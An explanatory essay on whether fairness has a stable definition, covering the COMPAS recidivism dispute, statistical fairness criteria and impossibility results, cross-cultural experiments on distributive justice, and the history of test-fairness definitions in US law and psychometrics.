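# Whether fairness and bias have stable definitions, and what the impossibility theorems imply

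## What do people mean when they call a decision unfair or biased?

Courts, banks, employers and public agencies often use predictions to decide whom to release before trial, whom to lend to and whom to hire. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies whether such decisions treat people fairly when a statistical model supplies the prediction. People disagreed about what makes a decision fair long before computers, and ideas of fair treatment have varied between societies, periods and kinds of decision. The field has also shown mathematically that several plausible statistical tests of fairness conflict, so no system can pass them all except in special cases.

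The modern debate grew out of a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that many US courts used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it the most extensively studied case in the field. Defendants answered a questionnaire, and software from Northpointe (now Equivant) turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending.

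ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared these scores with what happened later. Reporters at the news organisation used a public records request to obtain scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records up to April 2016. Their error analysis covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They counted any new arrest in that period as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some minor offences, and combined "medium" and "high" scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had higher-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had low scores.

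Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own counts gave this some support, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. In July 2016, ProPublica replied that it stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. That same month, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The figures describe one tool in one county a decade ago, but they remain useful because the two sides agreed on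 most of the numbers and still disagreed about fairness.

### The confusion table and its rates

A confusion table sorts people by what a model predicted and what then happened. These are ProPublica's counts:

| | Black, low score | Black, higher-risk score | White, low score | White, higher-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

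Let A be a person's group, Y the outcome (1 if the person reoffends) and D the model's label (1 for "higher risk"). The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, written P(Y = 1 | A = a), the probability that Y is 1 given that the person belongs to group a. The false positive rate is the share of the group's non-reoffenders whom the model labels higher risk, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). The false negative rate is the share of the group's reoffenders whom the model does not label higher risk, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). The positive predictive value is the share of people labeled higher risk in the group who reoffend, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a).

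| Quantity | Share of whom | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone in the group | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | everyone in the group | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | people who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
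| Reoffended despite a low score | people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the second column. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who had been scored higher risk, while the predictive value is the share of people scored higher risk who did reoffend. These measures are easy to confuse. ProPublica's July answer gave 45 percent as the share of Black "higher risk" defendants whom the score had misclassified, but 45 percent is the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend who had been scored higher risk. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, so changing the denominator reverses the direction of the gap. There is also more than one way to measure how often the score was right. The 61 percent in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the original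 news story, is the predictive value for all defendants together. If correct low scores are also counted, the label was right for 65 percent.

ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders, which affects the two sides' figures unequally. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) applied a consistent cutoff to the screening dates and found a two-year reoffending rate of 36.2 percent, compared with 45.1 percent in ProPublica's dataset. The correction changes the predictive values, including the 63 and 59 percent, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders. It barely changes the error rates, which are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

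### Four fairness criteria

A fairness criterion is a condition, usually statistical, proposed as a test of whether a decision rule is fair. Researchers have proposed dozens. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, reduces them to three basic types, called independence, separation and sufficiency. In the notation below, S is the score and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

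Independence, or demographic parity, holds when scores or decisions have the same distribution in each group (S ⊥ A). For a yes-or-no label, this means that the model flags the same share of every group. COMPAS failed this test, flagging 59 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other. The moral basis for the criterion is that all groups have an equal claim to receive the benefit in question or to be spared the burden. It also appeals to people who distrust the outcome data, because it doesn't use them. Its weakness is that a decision-maker can satisfy it while taking less care with one group than another. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits will do worse on average, giving their group a bad record.

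Separation, or equalized odds, holds when scores or decisions have the same distribution across groups among people with the same actual outcome (S ⊥ A | Y). For a yes-or-no label, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, the standard behind ProPublica's complaint. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, connect separation with the perspective of the people being judged. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in being no more likely to be wrongly flagged than any other such defendant. Separation also draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. However, when base rates differ, even the most accurate possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them can mean predicting less accurately for some group than is possible.

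Sufficiency holds when people with the same score or decision have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to (Y ⊥ A | S). For a yes-or-no label, this includes equal positive predictive values, which Northpointe cited in its defence. Mitchell and colleagues associate sufficiency with the decision-maker, who knows the score at the time but cannot know the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that if sufficiency fails, a judge would have to read "high risk" differently for Black and white defendants. On ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS label came close to sufficiency. Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, for both the low and higher risk labels. By this standard, the small discrepancy favours Black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica charged.

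Calibration within groups is a stronger form of sufficiency in which the score is also a probability: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. In every group, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. A score from 1 to 10 is not a probability, but if it satisfies sufficiency, replacing each value with the frequency of the outcome at that value makes it calibrated. The moral idea is honesty about evidence, so a stated risk of 70 percent should be a risk of 70 percent for everyone who receives it. Ordinary machine learning often comes close to calibration without special effort, provided that group membership is recorded in the data or can be inferred from it.

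The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the maxim "treat like cases alike" can support either side of the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether "like" means having the same eventual outcome or the same score. Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires either one.

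### Senses of "bias"

ProPublica called the score biased and Northpointe called it unbiased, and each could point to an established use of the word. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They doubt that "algorithmic bias" has a single coherent meaning in the recidivism case. At least four senses are in common use.

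In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) cites the textbook definition, which is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value of the quantity. ProPublica came near this sense in its July answer when it noted that COMPAS put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk category although only 51 percent reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants although 39 percent did. These gaps are weak evidence of statistical bias, because even a perfectly accurate risk score can flag a different share of a group than the share that reoffends. If every member of a group had a 51 percent risk and the cut-off were 50 percent, such a score would flag the whole group, though only about 51 percent would reoffend.

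The data can contain systematic error too. Police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, and arrest records would then overstate that group's offending. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish this from what they call societal bias, where the data accurately describe a world that is itself objectionable. Better measurement would remove the systematic error but not the societal bias.

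Bias can also mean prejudice, a hostile or stereotyped attitude that a person holds, knowingly or not. The prejudices of people who build or use a system may shape it, but ProPublica's tables do not measure anyone's attitudes. A score can have unequal error rates even if its designers are not prejudiced, and a prejudiced designer could in principle produce a score with equal error rates.

A third sense is reliance on a protected trait, such as race or sex. US law speaks of disparate treatment when someone treats people differently because of such a trait. COMPAS did not take race as an input, so it was unbiased in the narrowest version of this sense. But many features that each correlate weakly with a trait can together reveal it almost perfectly, and *Classification* explains that a model without access to the trait may reconstruct it from the other features and behave much as before. In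 a regression, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same prior crimes and the same later reoffending. This association does not show that race itself affected the score, because COMPAS also covered family, attitudes, relationships and social exclusion, which the regression did not hold fixed.

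Finally, many people call a rule biased because its results are unequal. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. One ethnic group lost schooling, even though the alphabetical order contained no error and nobody had to be prejudiced for this to happen. The corresponding legal term is disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification.

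Unequal results alone do not settle whether anyone did wrong. Danks and London point to professions such as aerospace engineering, where 7.8 percent of workers are women in the figures they cite, and speech and language pathology, where 97 percent are. Both workforces differ from the general population, but judging whether either imbalance is wrong requires a moral standard and more facts about how it arose. Standards of bias can also conflict. If the law forbids the use of an informative variable, a model that omits it may be biased by the statistical standard but not by the legal one.

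### Individuals and groups, procedures and outcomes

The criteria above compare rates between groups. An individual may instead complain that another person, similar in the relevant ways, got better treatment. An individual's complaint may also involve no comparison, since a defendant who stays in jail because of a mistaken score can object to the mistake whatever the error rate among other people. Raising the false positive rate for white defendants from 23 to 45 percent would equalize that rate between the groups but would not help any Black defendant.

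Measures that help a group can also give individuals new reasons to complain. One way to equalize error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group. Two people with the same score may then receive different labels, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) counts as a violation of individual fairness. Calibration gives an individual only limited assurance, because it describes everyone who receives a given score as a group and does not show what any one of them will do.

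A fair procedure can also produce unfair outcomes, as in Toronto, where the boards applied the same rule to everyone, with unequal effects. It is harder to notice when unequal treatment produces equal outcomes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model might favour a group on the basis of one feature and disfavour it on the basis of another, so that the effects cancel out. The groups then receive favourable predictions at equal rates, although the model arrives at those predictions differently for each group. Someone who cares about equal treatment would have reason to object, even though someone who cares only about outcomes would not. Other people take procedural fairness to mean something that outcome data can't record, such as the chance to contest a decision and get a hearing.

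### Predictions and decisions

A risk score predicts whether a person will reoffend, but someone must weigh the possible mistakes to decide whether to detain that person. Suppose that detaining a person who would not have reoffended does harm F, and that releasing a person who goes on to reoffend does harm M. If the risk is p, detention has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 0.5. If a court regards wrongful detention as ten times worse, the cut-off is about 0.91, and far fewer people go to jail on the same scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) varied such weights on the COMPAS data and obtained widely different decision rules from the same scores.

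How a prediction is used also determines whom an error harms. A false positive does grave harm if a high score leads to jail, but it may benefit the person if a high score leads to an offer of helpful services. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make a similar point about universities that predict student success and measure it by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, the prediction may hurt them when it guides admissions or financial aid but help them when it guides support.

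A finding about a score therefore does not by itself show whether the decisions made with it are fair or biased. ProPublica evaluated the "higher risk" label and did not measure how judges used it. Judges may depart from a score, and may do so more often for one group than for another. A statistically sound score can also serve an unjust policy.

### Two separate questions

People who say that fairness has no fixed definition may mean that the concept changes, so that what counts as fair in one society or century does not in another. Or they may mean that the criteria people hold at one place and time cannot all be met together. These claims are logically independent, but they are easy to confuse because both seem to leave a designer without a target.

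Whether a definition of fairness is stable is a separate question from whether any system can satisfy it. If every society had always agreed that a fair risk score must have equal error rates across groups and must also mean the same thing for each group, the definition would be stable, but no imperfect score could meet it where base rates differed. If one generation cared only about equal selection rates and the next only about equal predictive values, the definition would have changed, but each generation could build a system that satisfied its own. People might also agree for ever on a single achievable criterion, or replace one unachievable pair of criteria with another.

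A proof that two fairness criteria conflict is therefore not evidence that the concept of fairness changes, and the criteria would still conflict even if everyone in the world accepted both. The COMPAS dispute bears directly only on whether criteria conflict, since ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about the same defendants in the same country and year. Whether the concept varies is an empirical and historical question that has to be answered by comparing societies and periods.

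## Do people in different societies agree on what is fair?

Two people can disagree about whether an inequality is fair because they hold different moral standards or because they believe different things about how it arose. Someone who thinks most fortunes come from hard work and someone who thinks they come from inheritance may share a standard and still disagree about taxes. To separate these two causes of disagreement, experimenters put people in many countries in the same situation and tell them exactly where the inequality came from.

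### Luck, merit and cost in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in September 2026. The polling company Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country in 2018. Each person acted as a spectator, an outsider who decides how to divide other people's money. Two real workers from an online labour market had done a job, and one was due to get 6 US dollars (adjusted for local prices) while the other got nothing. The spectator could leave this as it was, change the split to 4.50 and 1.50, or give each worker 3 dollars.

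The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the luck treatment, a lottery had decided which worker got the money. In the merit treatment, the money went to the more productive worker. The cost treatment also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost, so the spectator could leave the split unchanged, change it to $3.60 and $1.20, or give each worker $2.

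If the workers end up with x and y, the researchers measure inequality as |x − y| / (x + y), which they treat as a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is 1 if the winner keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. Each person saw a randomly chosen version, so a difference between the average results shows the effect of the version itself.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), which presented a draft of the results, put the effect of merit at 0.26 and the effect of cost at 0.05. *A global geography of justice*, an account of the 2025 working paper in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives average inequality as 0.366 under luck, 0.417 under luck with a cost and 0.678 under merit, which makes the effect of merit 0.31 and the effect of cost 0.05. The effect of merit is therefore about five times that of cost in the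 first account and about six times in the second. Losing half the transferred money made little difference to most of these spectators, although economists have often described attitudes to inequality as a trade-off between equality and efficiency.

The draft also ranked the countries:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality left in place under luck | Norway, Canada, Netherlands | China, Vietnam, India |
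| Inequality left in place under merit | Bangladesh, Tanzania, Malawi | Vietnam, Estonia, China |
| Effect of merit compared with luck | India, China, Bangladesh | Canada, Australia, Portugal |

Countries disagreed mostly about luck. Norwegians usually shared out lottery winnings, while Chinese spectators often let the winner keep everything, so merit had little effect on their decisions. Merit also had little effect in Bangladesh, but there the reason was that many spectators evened out earnings even when one worker had produced more. According to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the published study, the view that merit justifies inequality but luck does not is most common in democratic countries that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. The study cannot show whether living with inequality leads people to accept it or whether their acceptance allows it to persist.

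*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) uses the spectators' choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. Egalitarians think inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance, and their share is the proportion of spectators who equalize even in the merit treatment. Libertarians accept both kinds of inequality, and their share is the proportion who accept inequality in the luck treatment. Meritocrats accept only inequality due to performance, and their share is the proportion who accept inequality in the merit treatment minus the proportion who accept it in the luck treatment. Because each spectator made only one choice, the method can estimate the shares in a population but cannot classify individuals.

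Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 percent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. These shares do not fit the averages in the same article. An average inequality of 0.366 when luck determined earnings means that at most 63 percent of spectators chose an equal split. If 30 percent also did so when merit determined earnings, no more than 33 percent can be meritocrats by the definition above, so the worldwide shares are uncertain. The pattern between countries is more certain, because the working paper itself describes the meritocratic view as most prevalent in the West and finds substantial support for the egalitarian and libertarian views in many countries.

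The three labels also simplify what people think. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most respondents took intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. They also found that high stakes did not significantly change the answers, which is some reassurance about experiments that use small sums.

A spectator keeps none of the money and never meets the workers, so neither greed nor fear of retaliation can explain the choice. This makes the design better than most at isolating judgments of fairness. It still leaves some doubt about spectators who change nothing, since they may think that the winner deserves the money or that a stranger has no business interfering. Some spectators may also not regard a lottery's result as arbitrary. Bertil Tungodden, one of the four researchers, remarks in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think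 are okay?* that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a meaning in every event.

People also accept inequality from some kinds of luck more readily than from others. Yusof and Sartor ran experiments in the United States, France and China in which workers earned different amounts because chance had matched them with buyers who needed different skills. Americans accepted this inequality more readily than inequality from pure chance, although the workers controlled neither, and the results in France and China were in the same direction. A person who rejects lottery winnings as unfair may therefore accept unequal earnings that result from luck in a market.

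### Children and small-scale societies

Almost everyone in a 60-country poll lives in a state with markets, wages and schools, so smaller societies offer a harder test of whether rewarding contribution comes naturally to people. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three places. The German children lived in a suburb. The Hai||om children came from a community of about 200 people in northern Namibia who live partly by gathering wild food and discourage anyone from accumulating wealth or status. The Samburu children came from a herding community in Kenya where the elders hold most of the wealth and make many of the decisions about it.

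Pairs of children who knew each other used magnetic rods to fish cubes out of two tanks. The experimenters had secretly made some cubes less magnetic, so that in one version one child caught nine and the other three. In a second version, each caught six. In a third, the children did not fish, and the experimenter assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other. Each pair then received 12 sweets or other treats in a tube and divided them with no adult in the room. The third version tested whether children were rewarding work or just copying the numbers of cubes.

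The German children divided the treats in proportion to what each had caught, while the Samburu children did not take each child's catch into account. The Hai||om children shared more equally than either other group and gave only limited weight to merit. Schäfer and her co-authors conclude that some basic notions of distributive justice are norms that a culture constructs rather than intuitions common to all humans.

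The results better support the narrower conclusion that children in these three places divide earnings differently by the time they reach school age. These children were dividing their own treats, so the outcome also depended on who was bolder, greedier or more concerned with staying friends. A Samburu child might recognize that a partner had earned more and still follow a rule that shares do not depend on contribution. The study also included only one community from each society, with fewer than 30 pairs in each version of the game.

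Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three bargaining games in 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A generous offer may therefore come from a sense of fairness or from a selfish concern that a low one will be rejected. In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the offer, so fear of rejection can't explain a gift. In the third game, an onlooker can give up some money to punish a player who has offered too little.

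People made larger offers in populations that bought more of their food, a measure of how much they depended on markets. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Members of world religions also tended to make larger offers, though not on every measure. Henrich and colleagues took this as evidence that fair treatment of strangers depends partly on norms and institutions that developed alongside large societies, not only on inborn psychology.

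Paying to punish a low offer is good evidence that the payer objects to it. The size of an offer is harder to interpret, because players may follow habits from ordinary life in an unfamiliar game. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made some of the lowest offers even though they share much of their food with one another. In earlier ultimatum games, reported by Henrich and colleagues in 2001, some Au and Gnau people in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. In both groups, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, so a refusal may have had little to do with whether the division was fair.

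How experimenters set up a game also affects the result. Language Log's *No word for fair?* quotes the economist Bart Wilson, who noted that average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 to 48 percent of the money around the world, and from 28 to 44 percent within the United States alone when the procedure was changed. Some apparent differences between cultures may therefore be differences between versions of the game, or between the everyday situations that each version calls to mind.

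### Is "fair" an English idea?

Wilson also made the stronger claim that "fair" is "one-to-one untranslatable into any other language", and that the concept may therefore not exist everywhere. He drew on the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* that fairness is a key value of English-speaking societies, and a fairly recent one. On her account, the modern sense of "unfair", as in "unfair competition", spread only in the nineteenth century. The phrase "fair play" is older, but its opposite was "foul play", and the idea of rules came from "play". Later "fair" absorbed that idea and came to describe all kinds of human dealings. Wierzbicka connects this with a broader change in moral thinking, from asking whether an outcome is good or just in itself to asking whether people followed acceptable rules.

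The linguist Mark Liberman replied to Wilson in January 2009 on the blog Language Log. He found "fair play" in texts about a century older than Wierzbicka's earliest examples, including a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, who died around 1506. In the fable, a badly frightened wolf asks the culprit whether he calls this fair play. No game is going on, so Henryson had already extended the phrase to conduct in general. The *Oxford English Dictionary* also has examples of "fair" meaning "equitably" or "honestly" from about 1300. Liberman accepted Wierzbicka's history of "unfair" and thought her larger argument about political culture might be right, but he wanted a testable version of it.

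The comparison with other languages is even weaker evidence for a missing concept. Wilson argued that German *gerecht* and French *juste* and *équitable* don't match "fair" exactly, since each can also mean "just" or "equitable". Liberman answered that "fair" has several meanings too, as in "a fair amount" and "fair to poor", and nobody concludes from this that English speakers confuse them. He had also seen no convincing evidence that language affects how people play the ultimatum game.

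Readers of the blog gave examples on both sides. A Slovenian speaker said that *pošten* almost exactly matches "fair", but that children still shout the borrowed word *fer*. In Swedish, *rättvis* means both "just" and "fair", which made it hard to translate the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness". His Swedish translator settled on a phrase that means roughly "justice as reasonableness". The example supports a modest version of Wierzbicka's view, that English makes it easy to separate fair procedure from justice in general, while other languages need more words to do it.

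That modest version matters for surveys. Almås and colleagues asked people whether the economic differences between rich and poor in their country were unfair, and the answers depend partly on the word a translator chose for "unfair". Translation is less of a problem for the choice about the workers' pay, because a spectator can move money from one person to another without using any word for fairness.

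### Fairness methods outside the United States

People who build automated systems also carry ideas of fairness from one country to another. The COMPAS dispute concerned Black and white defendants in Florida, and much of the field's early work used US data and focused on the groups that US law protects. To see how well such methods fit India, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people, mostly researchers and activists who work with marginalized communities, and examined how organizations in the country were using algorithms (*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, 2021).

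Some of the misfit is about which groups to compare. In India, caste, religion, gender, class and ethnicity all affect how people fare, and a surname can reveal several of them at once. The fairness criteria can accommodate this, because independence, separation and sufficiency refer only to a group A, which can be a caste as easily as a race. But a developer who tests a system only for the groups familiar from American practice may approve it without checking the divisions that matter most in India.

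Incomplete and unreliable data are a deeper problem. Women, rural people and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples) are less likely to have internet access, so they leave fewer records. Members of a household often share a phone, so records that seem to describe one person may describe several. Every criterion in the previous section compares rates only among people in the data, so a system could satisfy all of them while missing most of a group. Separation and sufficiency also require reliable records of outcomes, which Indian institutions often lack for the poorest people.

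Sambasivan and colleagues also found that people harmed by a system had few ways to contest it, and that developers used practices on Indian users that they would have avoided in the West. They warn that adjusting a model's fairness tests to local groups could be superficial while its makers are so distant from the people it affects. They interviewed experts and advocates, so their study identifies ways systems go wrong but does not measure how common they are. It also does not show that Indians have a different idea of fairness, because people anywhere would make most of the same complaints, such as being left out of the records or having nobody to appeal to.

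Later work has measured the first of these problems. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal et al., 2023) tested language models on pairs of sentences, one repeating a stereotype about caste or religion in India and the other reversing it. Most of the models favoured the stereotype, and more strongly than they did for the gender and race stereotypes that Western researchers usually test. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model that does well on one country's stereotypes may do badly on another's.

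### Common ground and disagreement

In the experiments with adults, many people gave up money, or took the trouble to move it, to get a division they preferred. People in many societies also accept unequal pay when contributions differ. Tungodden told Science Norway that people all over the world were much more accepting of inequality when it reflected performance. The Samburu children are the clearest exception here, but they were dividing treats with friends, whereas the adults were judging strangers' wages.

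Societies differ most over what to do when nobody has earned the advantage, and this difference extends to how adults treat children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute money between two children who had completed the same task when only one had been rewarded. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalize the money.

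Societies also differ over who has a claim to equal concern. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how much their altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. In countries where people were more even-handed between their own group and outsiders, they also trusted a wider circle of people. This limits what the pay experiment can show, because its workers were strangers to everyone. Two societies could agree on how to divide money between strangers but disagree on how much more a cousin or neighbour should get.

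People differ in what they believe causes inequality as well as in what they consider fair. Almås and colleagues found that people around the world generally think inequality comes more from luck than from merit, and that both beliefs about its source and views of fairness help explain attitudes to redistribution. In the 2020 draft, the two were uncorrelated, so a person's view of what is fair does not predict what they think causes inequality. These experiments do not settle the philosophical question of whether people hold different concepts of fairness or apply the same concept differently.

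National averages also hide a great deal of disagreement within each country. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) stress that beliefs about fair pay differ within countries as well as between them. Almås and colleagues had earlier compared Norway and the United States and found a similar share of meritocrats in both. Norway had many more egalitarians and the United States many more libertarians, but each country had people of all three kinds. A developer who adapted a system to the most common view in each country would still be imposing a rule that many people there consider unfair.

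## How have official definitions of fair treatment changed?

The official US rules on tests, pensions and hiring have changed several times since the 1960s. Legislatures, courts and testing bodies have to adopt some rule even when the people it binds disagree about fairness, and they leave dated records of what they chose. A rule can change while the idea of fairness behind it stays the same, because lawmakers may apply that idea to new facts or to more groups, or change how much weight they give fairness against other aims, such as efficiency.

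### Four definitions of a fair test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Title VI prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Critics soon asked whether the tests that colleges and employers used broke these rules. The research that followed, from 1966 to 1976, produced several definitions of fairness identical to ones that computer scientists proposed some 40 years later (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

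T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, defined bias as a consistent error of prediction. Suppose a college fits one regression line to all its students, to predict the average grades earned at each test score. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased against a group whose members regularly earn better grades than the line predicts. If the same line fits every group, the test is unbiased.

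Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence that the SAT was biased in her sense. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, an error in their favour by her standard. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the grades may themselves be biased, perhaps more than the test.

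In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a group can lose out even when one prediction line fits every group. An imperfect test may separate two groups more widely than their later performance does, so a strict cut-off excludes many members of the lower-scoring group who would have succeeded. He proposed admitting groups in proportion to their success rates. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another could do the work, the shares of each group admitted should be in the ratio 50 to 80. With D = 1 for "selected" and Y = 1 for "succeeds", the ratio P(D = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a) must be the same in every group, even if that requires different cut-offs.

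Nancy Cole, of the American College Testing Program, argued that applicants who would succeed if given a place should be equally likely to get one, whichever group they belong to. Her definition requires equal true positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), which is half of what is now called separation. In 1973 Robert Linn described the reverse condition, without recommending it. It requires equal success rates among the people selected, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a). Northpointe later cited this condition, equal predictive value, in defence of COMPAS.

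A worked example in Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how much depends on the choice of definition. In it, 500 applicants, including 100 from a minority, compete for 100 places. The same regression line relates test scores to later performance in both groups. On average, the minority applicants score one standard deviation lower on the test but would perform only half a standard deviation worse. If all 500 were admitted, 31 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority would succeed.

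| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: take the highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike: select in proportion to success | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole: equal chances for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% |

Even fewer minority applicants would be admitted under Linn's condition than under Cleary's. With a shared cut-off, a larger share of the minority applicants who pass have scores just above it, so they succeed slightly less often than the majority applicants who pass. Equalizing the success rates would require a higher cut-off for minority applicants.

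Cole's main argument was that the institution should bear the consequences of a poor test, because it chose the test. When a test predicts badly for one group, members of that group rarely get high predicted scores, so Cleary's approach selects few of them. In another of Cole's examples, it selects no minority applicants, although 15.9 percent of them could succeed. Cole's rule lowered the overall success rate of the people selected in that example from 81 to 75 percent. Under her rule, the institution turns away some majority applicants with better prospects than some of the minority applicants it accepts. The worse the test predicts for a group, the more of that group the institution may have to accept.

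### Darlington's proof

In 1971, before Cole and Linn wrote, Richard Darlington showed that definitions like these conflict. He expressed each definition as the correlation between group and score that a fair test should have. A correlation, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Let A be group membership coded as a number, S the test score and Y later performance.

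| Definition | Required value of ρ(A,S) | Value if ρ(A,Y) = 0.2 and ρ(S,Y) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Cleary | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(S,Y) | 0.4 |
| (2) Thorndike | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| (3) Group has no effect on the score beyond performance | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(S,Y) | 0.1 |
| (4) Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's definition implies that once the score is known, group membership does not help predict performance. In terms of correlations, this means that ρ(A,Y) = ρ(A,S) × ρ(S,Y), and dividing both sides by ρ(S,Y) gives the first formula. Definition (3) reverses the roles of score and performance, so that once performance is known, group membership does not help predict the score. Cole noted that her model satisfies this formula.

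Suppose that performance differs between the groups, so ρ(A,Y) is not zero, and that the test is useful but imperfect, so ρ(S,Y) lies between 0 and 1. Dividing ρ(A,Y) by ρ(S,Y) then moves it away from zero, and multiplying it by ρ(S,Y) moves it towards zero. The first three formulas therefore give three different values, none of them zero, so no such test can satisfy more than one of the four definitions.

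Some or all of the definitions agree in two special cases. If the test predicts performance perfectly, ρ(S,Y) is 1, so dividing or multiplying by it changes nothing and the first three definitions agree. If performance is uncorrelated with group, ρ(A,Y) is 0 and all four agree. The theorems that computer scientists proved after the COMPAS dispute have the same two exceptions.

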